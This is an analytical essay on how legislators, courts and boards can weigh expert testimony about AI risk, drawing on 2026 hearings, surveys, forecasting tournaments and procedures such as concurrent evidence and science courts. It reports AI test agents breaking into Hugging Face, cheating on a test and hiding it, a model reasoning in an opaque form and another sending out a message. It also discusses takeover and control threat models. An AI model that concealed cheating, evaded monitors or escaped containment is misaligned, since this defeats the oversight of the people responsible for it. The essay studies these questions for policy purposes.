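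The simplest remedy is a dissenting memo. Whenever managers ask the board to approve something dangerous, they should have to attach the best case against it, written by someone who believes it. NASA's senior officials did not know that engineers had opposed launching Challenger, and they would have learned it from one page by Boisjoly. Sincerity matters because the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found in experiments that people think more creatively in response to someone who really disagrees than to an appointed devil's advocate. If nobody dissents, the managers should have to ask specialists individually and name them, since silence on a conference call is easy to misread.

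Company lawyers may object to asking for such a memo, because shareholders could obtain it after an accident and use it to show that the directors knew of the danger. But directors who recorded good reasons for rejecting the memo would have a stronger defence than directors who had never asked for one. The lawyers' objection would be more serious if engineers softened their memos because they expected them to be used in court.

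## What lawmakers and courts have been told about AI risk

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and some of their former staff had to answer questions about risk in public. OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within a month, lawmakers in Washington and New York were asking specialists whether to believe him.

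### Ten hours in New York

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as one committee, for the first time since 2022, to consider ten AI bills. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records a ten-hour session with 106 speakers. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bills would stop companies from selling an AI system in the city unless independent reviewers had validated it and it had an emergency off switch. They would also reward whistleblowers and let residents sue if a tool harmed them after someone had bypassed its safeguards.

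The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, invited five chief executives, but four of the companies sent staff instead. Chen (2026) lists them in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Logan Graham runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, while Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google work on policy. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Menin plans to go to court over it.

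Three former researchers also testified. Coxon came voluntarily and said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, which could end in extinction. The council had subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Dwyer replied that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was acceptable (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Menin called this "flippant at best". Cahill said he did not have a precise framework in front of him (BKReader, *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*).

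Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. If the possible loss is human extinction, most precautions are justified even when the risk is far below 1%, so a council should take them at any of Dwyer's three figures. The exact number matters only for drastic measures, such as stopping development altogether. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. A council member could have asked to see that case for the model OpenAI was then training and found out whether it existed, even though she might not have been able to judge it.

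Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked AI companies which guardrail they would resist most. His office's press release, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026), treats the answer as a guide to what lawmakers should pursue. The question is a clever way to get information from people who know more than the questioner. But a company may resist a rule because it is expensive and useless, and a witness who understands the question's purpose can name a rule the company doesn't mind.

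The former researchers' most useful evidence was probably what they had seen at work. Coxon said AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people no longer check it carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover the Hugging Face break-in. Turner said he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed terms for a Pentagon contract, and Gioino reports that he complained that Google signed while colleagues were still evaluating the terms. A council that can subpoena records could check all of these claims, but it could not use records to check whether the "one in three" estimate was right.

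The ten bills were still proposals after the hearing. In November the council did pass a ban on surveillance pricing that Menin had sponsored (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). Surveillance pricing means using personal data to decide what to charge each customer, so members could vote on the ban without having an opinion about losing control of AI.

### What senators heard

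Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on 16 September for colleagues of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who now criticises its direction; Max Tegmark, the physicist who found the gap in the collider safety argument and later co-founded a group that urges caution on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The programme included nobody from the large AI companies and no prominent sceptic, so the senators were in much the same position as people in the debate experiments who heard only one adviser.

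The public hearing on 30 September had a wider panel. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Altman declined and that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained what had happened in July. According to his figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

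Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, called such incidents "warning shots". A senator asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. He answered "minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, was more measured, saying that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily producing new ones. In one case, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

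In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He feared that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. His estimate is for a technical milestone, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe unlikely. He also testified in New York five days later, so a lawmaker who tallies warnings across the two hearings should count his only once.

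Several senators were more interested in China. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue AI agents operate freely. Their disagreement could decide how a senator votes, but none of the five witnesses testified as a China specialist.

People who agreed about the danger of AI still disagreed about the law. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported talks on a Senate bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

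### The case that the danger is overstated

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much more careful case against the warnings in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over a similar period. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if laboratories improve AI quickly, it will spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

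They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A brilliant system with no money, permissions or authority can't do much damage. They expect companies to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. They don't think safety depends entirely on giving a system the right aims. Engineers already protect computer networks from unreliable or hostile components by limiting permissions, monitoring behaviour and building in ways to shut components down.

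In an essay the year before, the two had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work from past cases or a well-tested theory, but extinction by AI has neither, which leaves personal judgment. Rae and Alexander's review of accident forecasting supports this criticism. But the criticism applies equally to very low estimates, so it gives lawmakers a reason to distrust all the estimates and doesn't show that the danger is small.

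In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, considered whether an AI system could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered germs or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each method would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule out extinction. The system would need to aim to cause extinction, gain control of physical equipment, persuade or trick people into helping, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

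In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, a response to the coverage of Coxon, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) adds that predicting extinction by 2030 requires more than predicting dangerous abilities by then. Somebody would also have to deploy the systems, and the systems would have to defeat the safeguards and eliminate humanity. He warns against multiplying guessed probabilities for these steps, because the steps may be linked. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%, but if they tend to happen together it could be close to 50%.

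The Hugging Face incident is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because one of the best-resourced AI companies failed to contain its own test. They could reply that this was a familiar kind of security failure, that stricter permissions would have prevented it, and that people regained control. Kokotajlo answers that later groups of agents will be better at hiding and hundreds of times larger. The dispute is then partly about whether controls will improve as fast as the systems they contain, and lawmakers can ask for evidence on that. OpenAI took days to notice the July break-in but only 15 minutes to detect a message that a model managed to send out on 20 September. The faster detection is encouraging, but these were different kinds of incident, and an undetected one would not appear in the comparison.

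Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on who may develop AI, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. But they support whistleblower protection, incident reporting and other ways to learn about the risks. A New York councillor who agreed with them could therefore vote for some measures like those Coxon wants.

### What each side stands to gain

Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests is easy to apply to the former employees. Coxon gave up his job. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let him keep them. These sacrifices are good evidence that the two men are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Kokotajlo also now leads a nonprofit that might struggle to raise money if people stopped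 worrying about AI. Turner left over the Pentagon contract, so we can't infer much from his resignation about how likely he thinks a takeover is.

One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers part of the fines that companies pay. This would probably lead more of them to come forward, but the council could no longer assume that insiders who accuse a company have nothing to gain and something to lose.

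Current employees have more to lose by speaking. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement about slowing the development of the most advanced models, according to a copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Almost a quarter signed anonymously. Many of the signatories probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But colleagues who talk every day are not independent witnesses, and the list doesn't show how many people read the statement and decided not to sign.

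Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three motives that critics have suggested for AI companies' warnings about AI: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from harms it is already doing, and to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Those earlier warnings are strong evidence that the current ones are not a recent marketing plan, but a person can sincerely believe in a danger and still favour regulations that suit his business.

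Companies that plan to sell shares to the public have another reason to mention dangers, because investors can sue them over risks they failed to disclose. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Lawyers write such warnings broadly, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic's managers expect a catastrophe.

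The sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and their reputations would suffer if AI soon proved as dangerous as Coxon fears. But anyone who has taken a public position has a reputation at stake, so considering interests does little to help lawmakers choose between independent academics and former employees. It helps more when they are deciding how far to trust a company that says its own model is safe.

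### Numbers for different events

The probabilities that lawmakers and newspaper readers saw that autumn measure different things, though they sound alike. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed AI debate. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives an estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against the main AI companies, repeats an estimate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025.

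| Speaker | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control of AI |
| Alex Turner | "Roughly one in three" | An AI takeover |
| Dario Amodei | About 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control very soon |
| Morgan Dwyer | "I don't know" | The worst case |

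Nanda, at 10%, isn't necessarily more optimistic than Turner, at one in three, because people might survive a takeover. The estimates in the column are for different events, so their average wouldn't be the probability of any of them.

In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

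Response rates in this series have been low. In 2022, 738 of the roughly 4,271 people contacted replied, or 17%. The rate was about 15% in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Worried people may be more likely to answer, so the organisers said little in the invitation about what they would ask.

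Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In the 2022 survey, 48% of those who answered the relevant question gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Even if all 738 respondents had answered that question, 48% of them would be only about 8% of everyone contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 8% to 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that half of them do.

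UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with Grace's results, which came from a different question. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about false information because she sees it every day.

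Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference, and while AI researchers know more than legislators about the systems, they know no more about how a pause would affect jobs or relations with China.

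### The forecasting record

The best test of experts' track records on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants debated for months, with rewards for persuading each other, but this did little to bring the two groups' views closer. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

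In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. On four measures of AI progress, including the mathematics prediction that Mollick mentioned to the Joint Committee, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and the specialists about 25%. Both groups had expected much slower progress. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

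Participants who thought extinction likely were no better or worse at the short-term questions than those who thought it unlikely, so a legislator has almost no reason to trust either group more on extinction. She does have reason not to quote the 2022 figures as if they were current, because the people who gave them expected AI to be far less capable by now than it is. That mistake should lead them to raise their estimates of the risk if they thought AI was harmless because it would stay weak, but not if, like Narayanan and Kapoor, they thought people could control a strong system.

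Individual witnesses also cite their own forecasting records. Kokotajlo told senators that researchers were losing the ability to follow models' reasoning "as I predicted". Committee staff could ask him for every dated forecast he has published and score them all, including the failures. They could do the same for sceptics, whose forecasts of slow adoption are just as easy to check.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

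AI companies hold much of the best evidence about AI and decide who may see it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on site.

METR got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Kokotajlo's fears depend on AI speeding up its own development, while sceptics expect bottlenecks to limit that effect.

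Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, especially to anyone who wants AI to slow down, but without the evidence, other specialists can't check the calculation for mistakes. Until another group sees the data, ten experts who cite the figure should count as one source.

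A legislator still has some grounds for trusting the assessment. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. But METR needs the companies' permission to do this work again, and readers can't know whether that affected its wording. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

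### AI risk in California courts

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI. After OpenAI's lawyers objected, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what he could say about threats to humanity. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and jurors could decide that without knowing how dangerous AI was. Her ruling was about relevance, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat the same testimony in a case about AI's dangers.

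On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu reports that the group is not asking for damages but wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but accepts that the incident was serious. A judge could decide most of this case from logs and emails, because it concerns a past event.

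In November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs ask for a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. In their complaint, they describe a series of unauthorised actions by AI agents and argue that worse will follow.

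The plaintiffs quote the defendants as evidence. Besides Amodei's 25% figure, they cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Courts generally let a party's own statements count against it. This puts the plaintiffs in a stronger position than the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, because the defendants in that case said there was no danger.

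These statements still vary in strength as evidence. Altman's remark sounds like a joke, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk gave no probability. Amodei's figure covers many kinds of bad future, and he presumably thinks his company makes them less likely. Using candour in this way also has a drawback, as it did in Cambridge when residents treated the scientists' pause as an admission of guilt. If an honest estimate can be used in a lawsuit, company lawyers will advise executives to answer as Dwyer did in New York.

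A judge might never reach the question of risk. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat, but the companies will probably argue that these groups have done only their usual work. If the case goes further, a 2012 ruling requires California judges to exclude speculative opinions from the plaintiffs' experts. A specialist could easily testify about how the agents got into Hugging Face, but before testifying that a future model may permanently escape human control, he would have to convince the judge that his reasoning was not speculative.

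## Ways to organise expert testimony, and how well each has worked

A committee that hears Jacob Coxon one day and Arvind Narayanan the next will learn what each man thinks, but perhaps not why they disagree. Judges, engineers and forecasters have invented several procedures for learning more from experts than they would from a speech and some questions. Many people who have tried these procedures are enthusiastic, but few could check whether their decisions improved, because they rarely knew the right answer.

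### Experts who testify together

In a survey that Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby published in 1999, Australian judges named bias more often than any other problem with expert evidence. Australian courts and tribunals had by then begun using concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify side by side. Lawyers call it hot-tubbing, and it usually works like this:

1. Each expert writes a report.
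2. The experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why.
3. At the hearing they sit together, and the judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time.
4. Each expert can comment on the other's answers and question him directly. The lawyers ask their own questions as well.

The joint statement lets the judge ignore everything the experts agree on, which is often most of the evidence. Having the experts sit together helps because an expert is more likely than a lawyer to notice when another expert dodges a technical question.

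Peter McClellan, a New South Wales judge who did much to spread concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, estimated that it could cut the time they spent giving evidence to as little as a fifth. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, and most of its members thought it made experts easier to compare. Hazel Genn found similar approval in a pilot scheme in Manchester, England, though only a handful of cases had reached trial. These findings reflect the opinions of people who used the method and can't show that it led to more correct rulings. The legal scholar Gary Edmond argued in 2009 that its supporters expect too much from putting scientists in a room together. Each side still picks its own expert, and a judge may assume that the more forceful one is the better scientist.

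Some evidence suggests that discussion removes needless disagreement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their differences in pairs and then revise their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in a different pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The comparison was between researchers in different pairs, so partners giving way to each other can't fully explain the rise. Some of it may have come from excluding less confident preferences. Some disagreements arose simply because one person had misread the proposal.

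A legislature could easily ask expert witnesses for a joint statement. Kokotajlo and Narayanan would probably agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that the company took days to notice. They would disagree about whether controls on AI will improve as fast as AI does, and members could spend the whole session on that question. But although a committee can compel witnesses to attend, it can't make them negotiate the statement in good faith.

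### Scientists chosen by the court

In the 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, saying that silicone had given them diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal cases, appointed four specialists to advise on the evidence, one each in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They read the studies, heard experts from both sides and each wrote a chapter on their field. In late 1998 they reported that the research did not show that implants caused these diseases.

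A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reached the same conclusion in 1999. It used largely the same studies, so its agreement is better evidence that Pointer's panel read them competently than that the studies were right.

The panel took two years, and Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one of the four scientists had financial dealings with an implant maker while serving on the panel, but Pointer kept him on. A panel also answers only the questions the judge asks. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, which the panel had not been asked about.

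Few judges appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging reported in 1993 that only about one in five of the federal judges they surveyed had ever done so. When judges did appoint an expert, the case nearly always came out as the expert had advised. That is a good reason to choose the expert carefully, since the choice may decide the case.

It would be hard to find four people who know AI well and have no stake in it. Many of the best-informed researchers work for AI companies, used to work for them, or depend on grants from people worried about its dangers. A legislature could publish a long list of candidates and their interests, then let each camp strike names, as lawyers do with jurors. This would remove the most partisan candidates but might also exclude the most knowledgeable.

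### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a more ambitious institution, which became known as the science court. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had not taken part in it. The panel would then publish a judgment on the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. In 1976 a White House advisory group led by Kantrowitz recommended testing the idea.

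The debate experiments give the science court some support, since people judging between two advocates did better than people who heard one. Its judges would also know far more than those participants did, although none of the experiments tested expert judges.

The science court came closest to being used in Minnesota in 1977, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered to convene one on whether the line endangered health, but the two sides never agreed on terms. The farmers also objected to the route, the approval process and the claim that the line was needed. A ruling that the line was safe would have left those objections unanswered and made the farmers look unreasonable.

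Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin thought this would happen in most disputes, because facts and values are too entangled for scientists to rule on one without affecting the other. Some scientists also disliked the idea of settling facts through adversarial argument. No government agency adopted the court, so Kantrowitz tested the procedure in smaller trials at universities.

A science court on AI could work for narrow questions about the past, such as whether a test really showed a model trying to escape. But the panel could report only that nobody knows whether people could control a superintelligent system. Politicians might find even that useful, though the advocates would fight hard over whether the finding favoured the company or its critics.

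### Asking what the field believes

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes replacing the Daubert standard. Lay judges and jurors would decide what the relevant community of experts believes, instead of who is right. In a Roundup trial, for example, jurors would decide whether specialists think glyphosate causes lymphoma, and witnesses would testify about surveys, reviews and the statements of professional bodies. Cheng's rule concerns the specialists' conclusion, whereas the Frye test concerns their method.

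He argues that jurors can judge whether most epidemiologists believe something, because that is a question about people, and jurors who could never assess a study of rats can assess a survey. The rule is still only a proposal, so there are no results to judge it by. The obvious objection is that lawyers would argue instead about which experts belong to the community. The World Health Organization's cancer agency and the EPA, for example, already disagree about whether glyphosate is likely to cause cancer. Experts may also agree because they have copied one another, which jurors would find difficult to detect.

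If experts have not reached a consensus, a side that has to prove one will lose. A legislature considering AI might therefore learn most by asking whether experts agree on weaker claims. Researchers are nowhere near agreement on the chance of extinction, but more than half of the respondents to Grace's survey put the chance of extinction, or of an equally permanent outcome, at 5% or higher. The closest thing the field has to a consensus may be that most experts think the danger is not negligible. That would be enough to justify cheap precautions, if the people who didn't respond to the survey hold roughly the same views as those who did.

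### Weighting experts by a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining experts' estimates of uncertain quantities. Each expert gives three figures for every question: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some are test questions whose answers only the organisers know. The organisers use these to calculate two scores. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly through bad luck. The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if their calibration is very poor.

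Suppose an expert gives a 90% range for the answer to each of ten test questions. If she is well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside her range about once, and otherwise about equally often in the lower and upper parts of it.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low figure | 1 | 2 |
| Truth between low and middle | 4 | 3 |
| Truth between middle and high | 4 | 3 |
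| Truth above the high figure | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Share of total weight | 80% | 20% |

B's narrower ranges double her information score, but missing four answers instead of two lowers her weight by far more. The regulator can apply these weights to the two experts' estimates of the chance of the £50 million accident. If A said 10% and B said 0.1%, the weighted average is about 8%. If A said 0.1% and B said 10%, it is about 2%, which is right at the regulator's threshold for buying the £1 million safeguard.

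Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a score that combined calibration and information, because they produced much more precise answers. Equal weights were better calibrated, which may matter more to someone mainly worried about false confidence.

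The main objection to weighting experts by their scores on test questions is that those questions may not resemble the real one. Scientists have used the method for decades to advise officials about the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the tests and the forecasts are both about volcanoes. For AI, the organisers could use questions about how soon models will reach some level of ability. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on such questions had no connection with how likely they thought extinction was. The weights would help forecast what AI will be able to do in two years, but using them to settle a dispute about extinction would give one camp a large advantage for a skill that might be irrelevant.

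### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what results would count against each of their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups discussed their reasons and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

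At the end, the median estimate was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

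This should discourage legislators who hope that the next few years will settle the argument. However, the study did show that much of the dispute was about how soon a disaster might happen, which a committee could not have guessed from the estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a disaster on the scale of a population collapse, extinction or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%.

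The main weakness is that the institute chose only a few participants, and chose them because they disagreed. Their estimates also date from 2023. Repeating the exercise with the same people would show whether events in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, had changed their estimates, and whether by more or less than they had predicted. In 2025 the institute took a different approach and started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects regular forecasts about AI from several hundred specialists and superforecasters. The panel won't resolve disagreements between experts, but it will build the track records that decision-makers now lack.

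### Standing panels

Three international bodies now try to do for AI what the ozone treaty's expert panels do for the atmosphere.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads about a hundred specialists who review the research. Full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026. They describe what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, but do not recommend policies. Bengio's team says expert opinion varies greatly on whether people could lose control of AI, and the team does not take a side.

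The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals and must summarise the evidence each year. The European Union's scientific panel has a narrower job but more influence over decisions. Under the AI Act, it can formally alert the European Commission that a particular model poses a serious risk, and the Commission can then demand documents and test the model.

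The ozone assessment is the best evidence that such bodies can help, but it was a single document that all the governments shared. Three panels with overlapping subjects would let each government quote whichever one suits it. The UN panel also starts without the American support that the ozone assessment had.

AI also changes much faster than the atmosphere. Because a yearly report can be out of date before officials read it, Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between its full reports in late 2025. A bigger obstacle is that an AI panel has to rely on what companies choose to publish, whereas the ozone scientists could take their own measurements from a plane.

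### Evaluators with access to the companies

None of these procedures can make a company disclose evidence it wants to withhold. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the newest models can do, and asked for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

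*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who does the testing.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
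| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it and before public release. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

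Inspectors already work inside other dangerous businesses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites banks, nuclear power plants and the factories where Pentagon staff watch contractors build weapons. Banking provides good evidence that inspectors make a difference. In 1983 an American regulator of savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left rather than move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that the institutions the office supervised then took more risks and were more likely to fail. The move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, so this is stronger evidence than most comparisons of well-supervised and badly supervised firms.

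Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what its supervisors had done wrong. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

Outside testers of AI have caught at least one problem before a release. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an OpenAI model that came out on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It got access on 26 October and told OpenAI four days later that, with one layer of protection switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The version with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the fault was in a backup, but neither a board nor a senator would have found it by asking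 questions.

OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, and it could have withheld the model or given SecureBio three days instead of three weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, who describes himself as "far from an expert", argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for making cooperation compulsory. Not all the companies object to government testing. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence and secure computers that no private tester can match.

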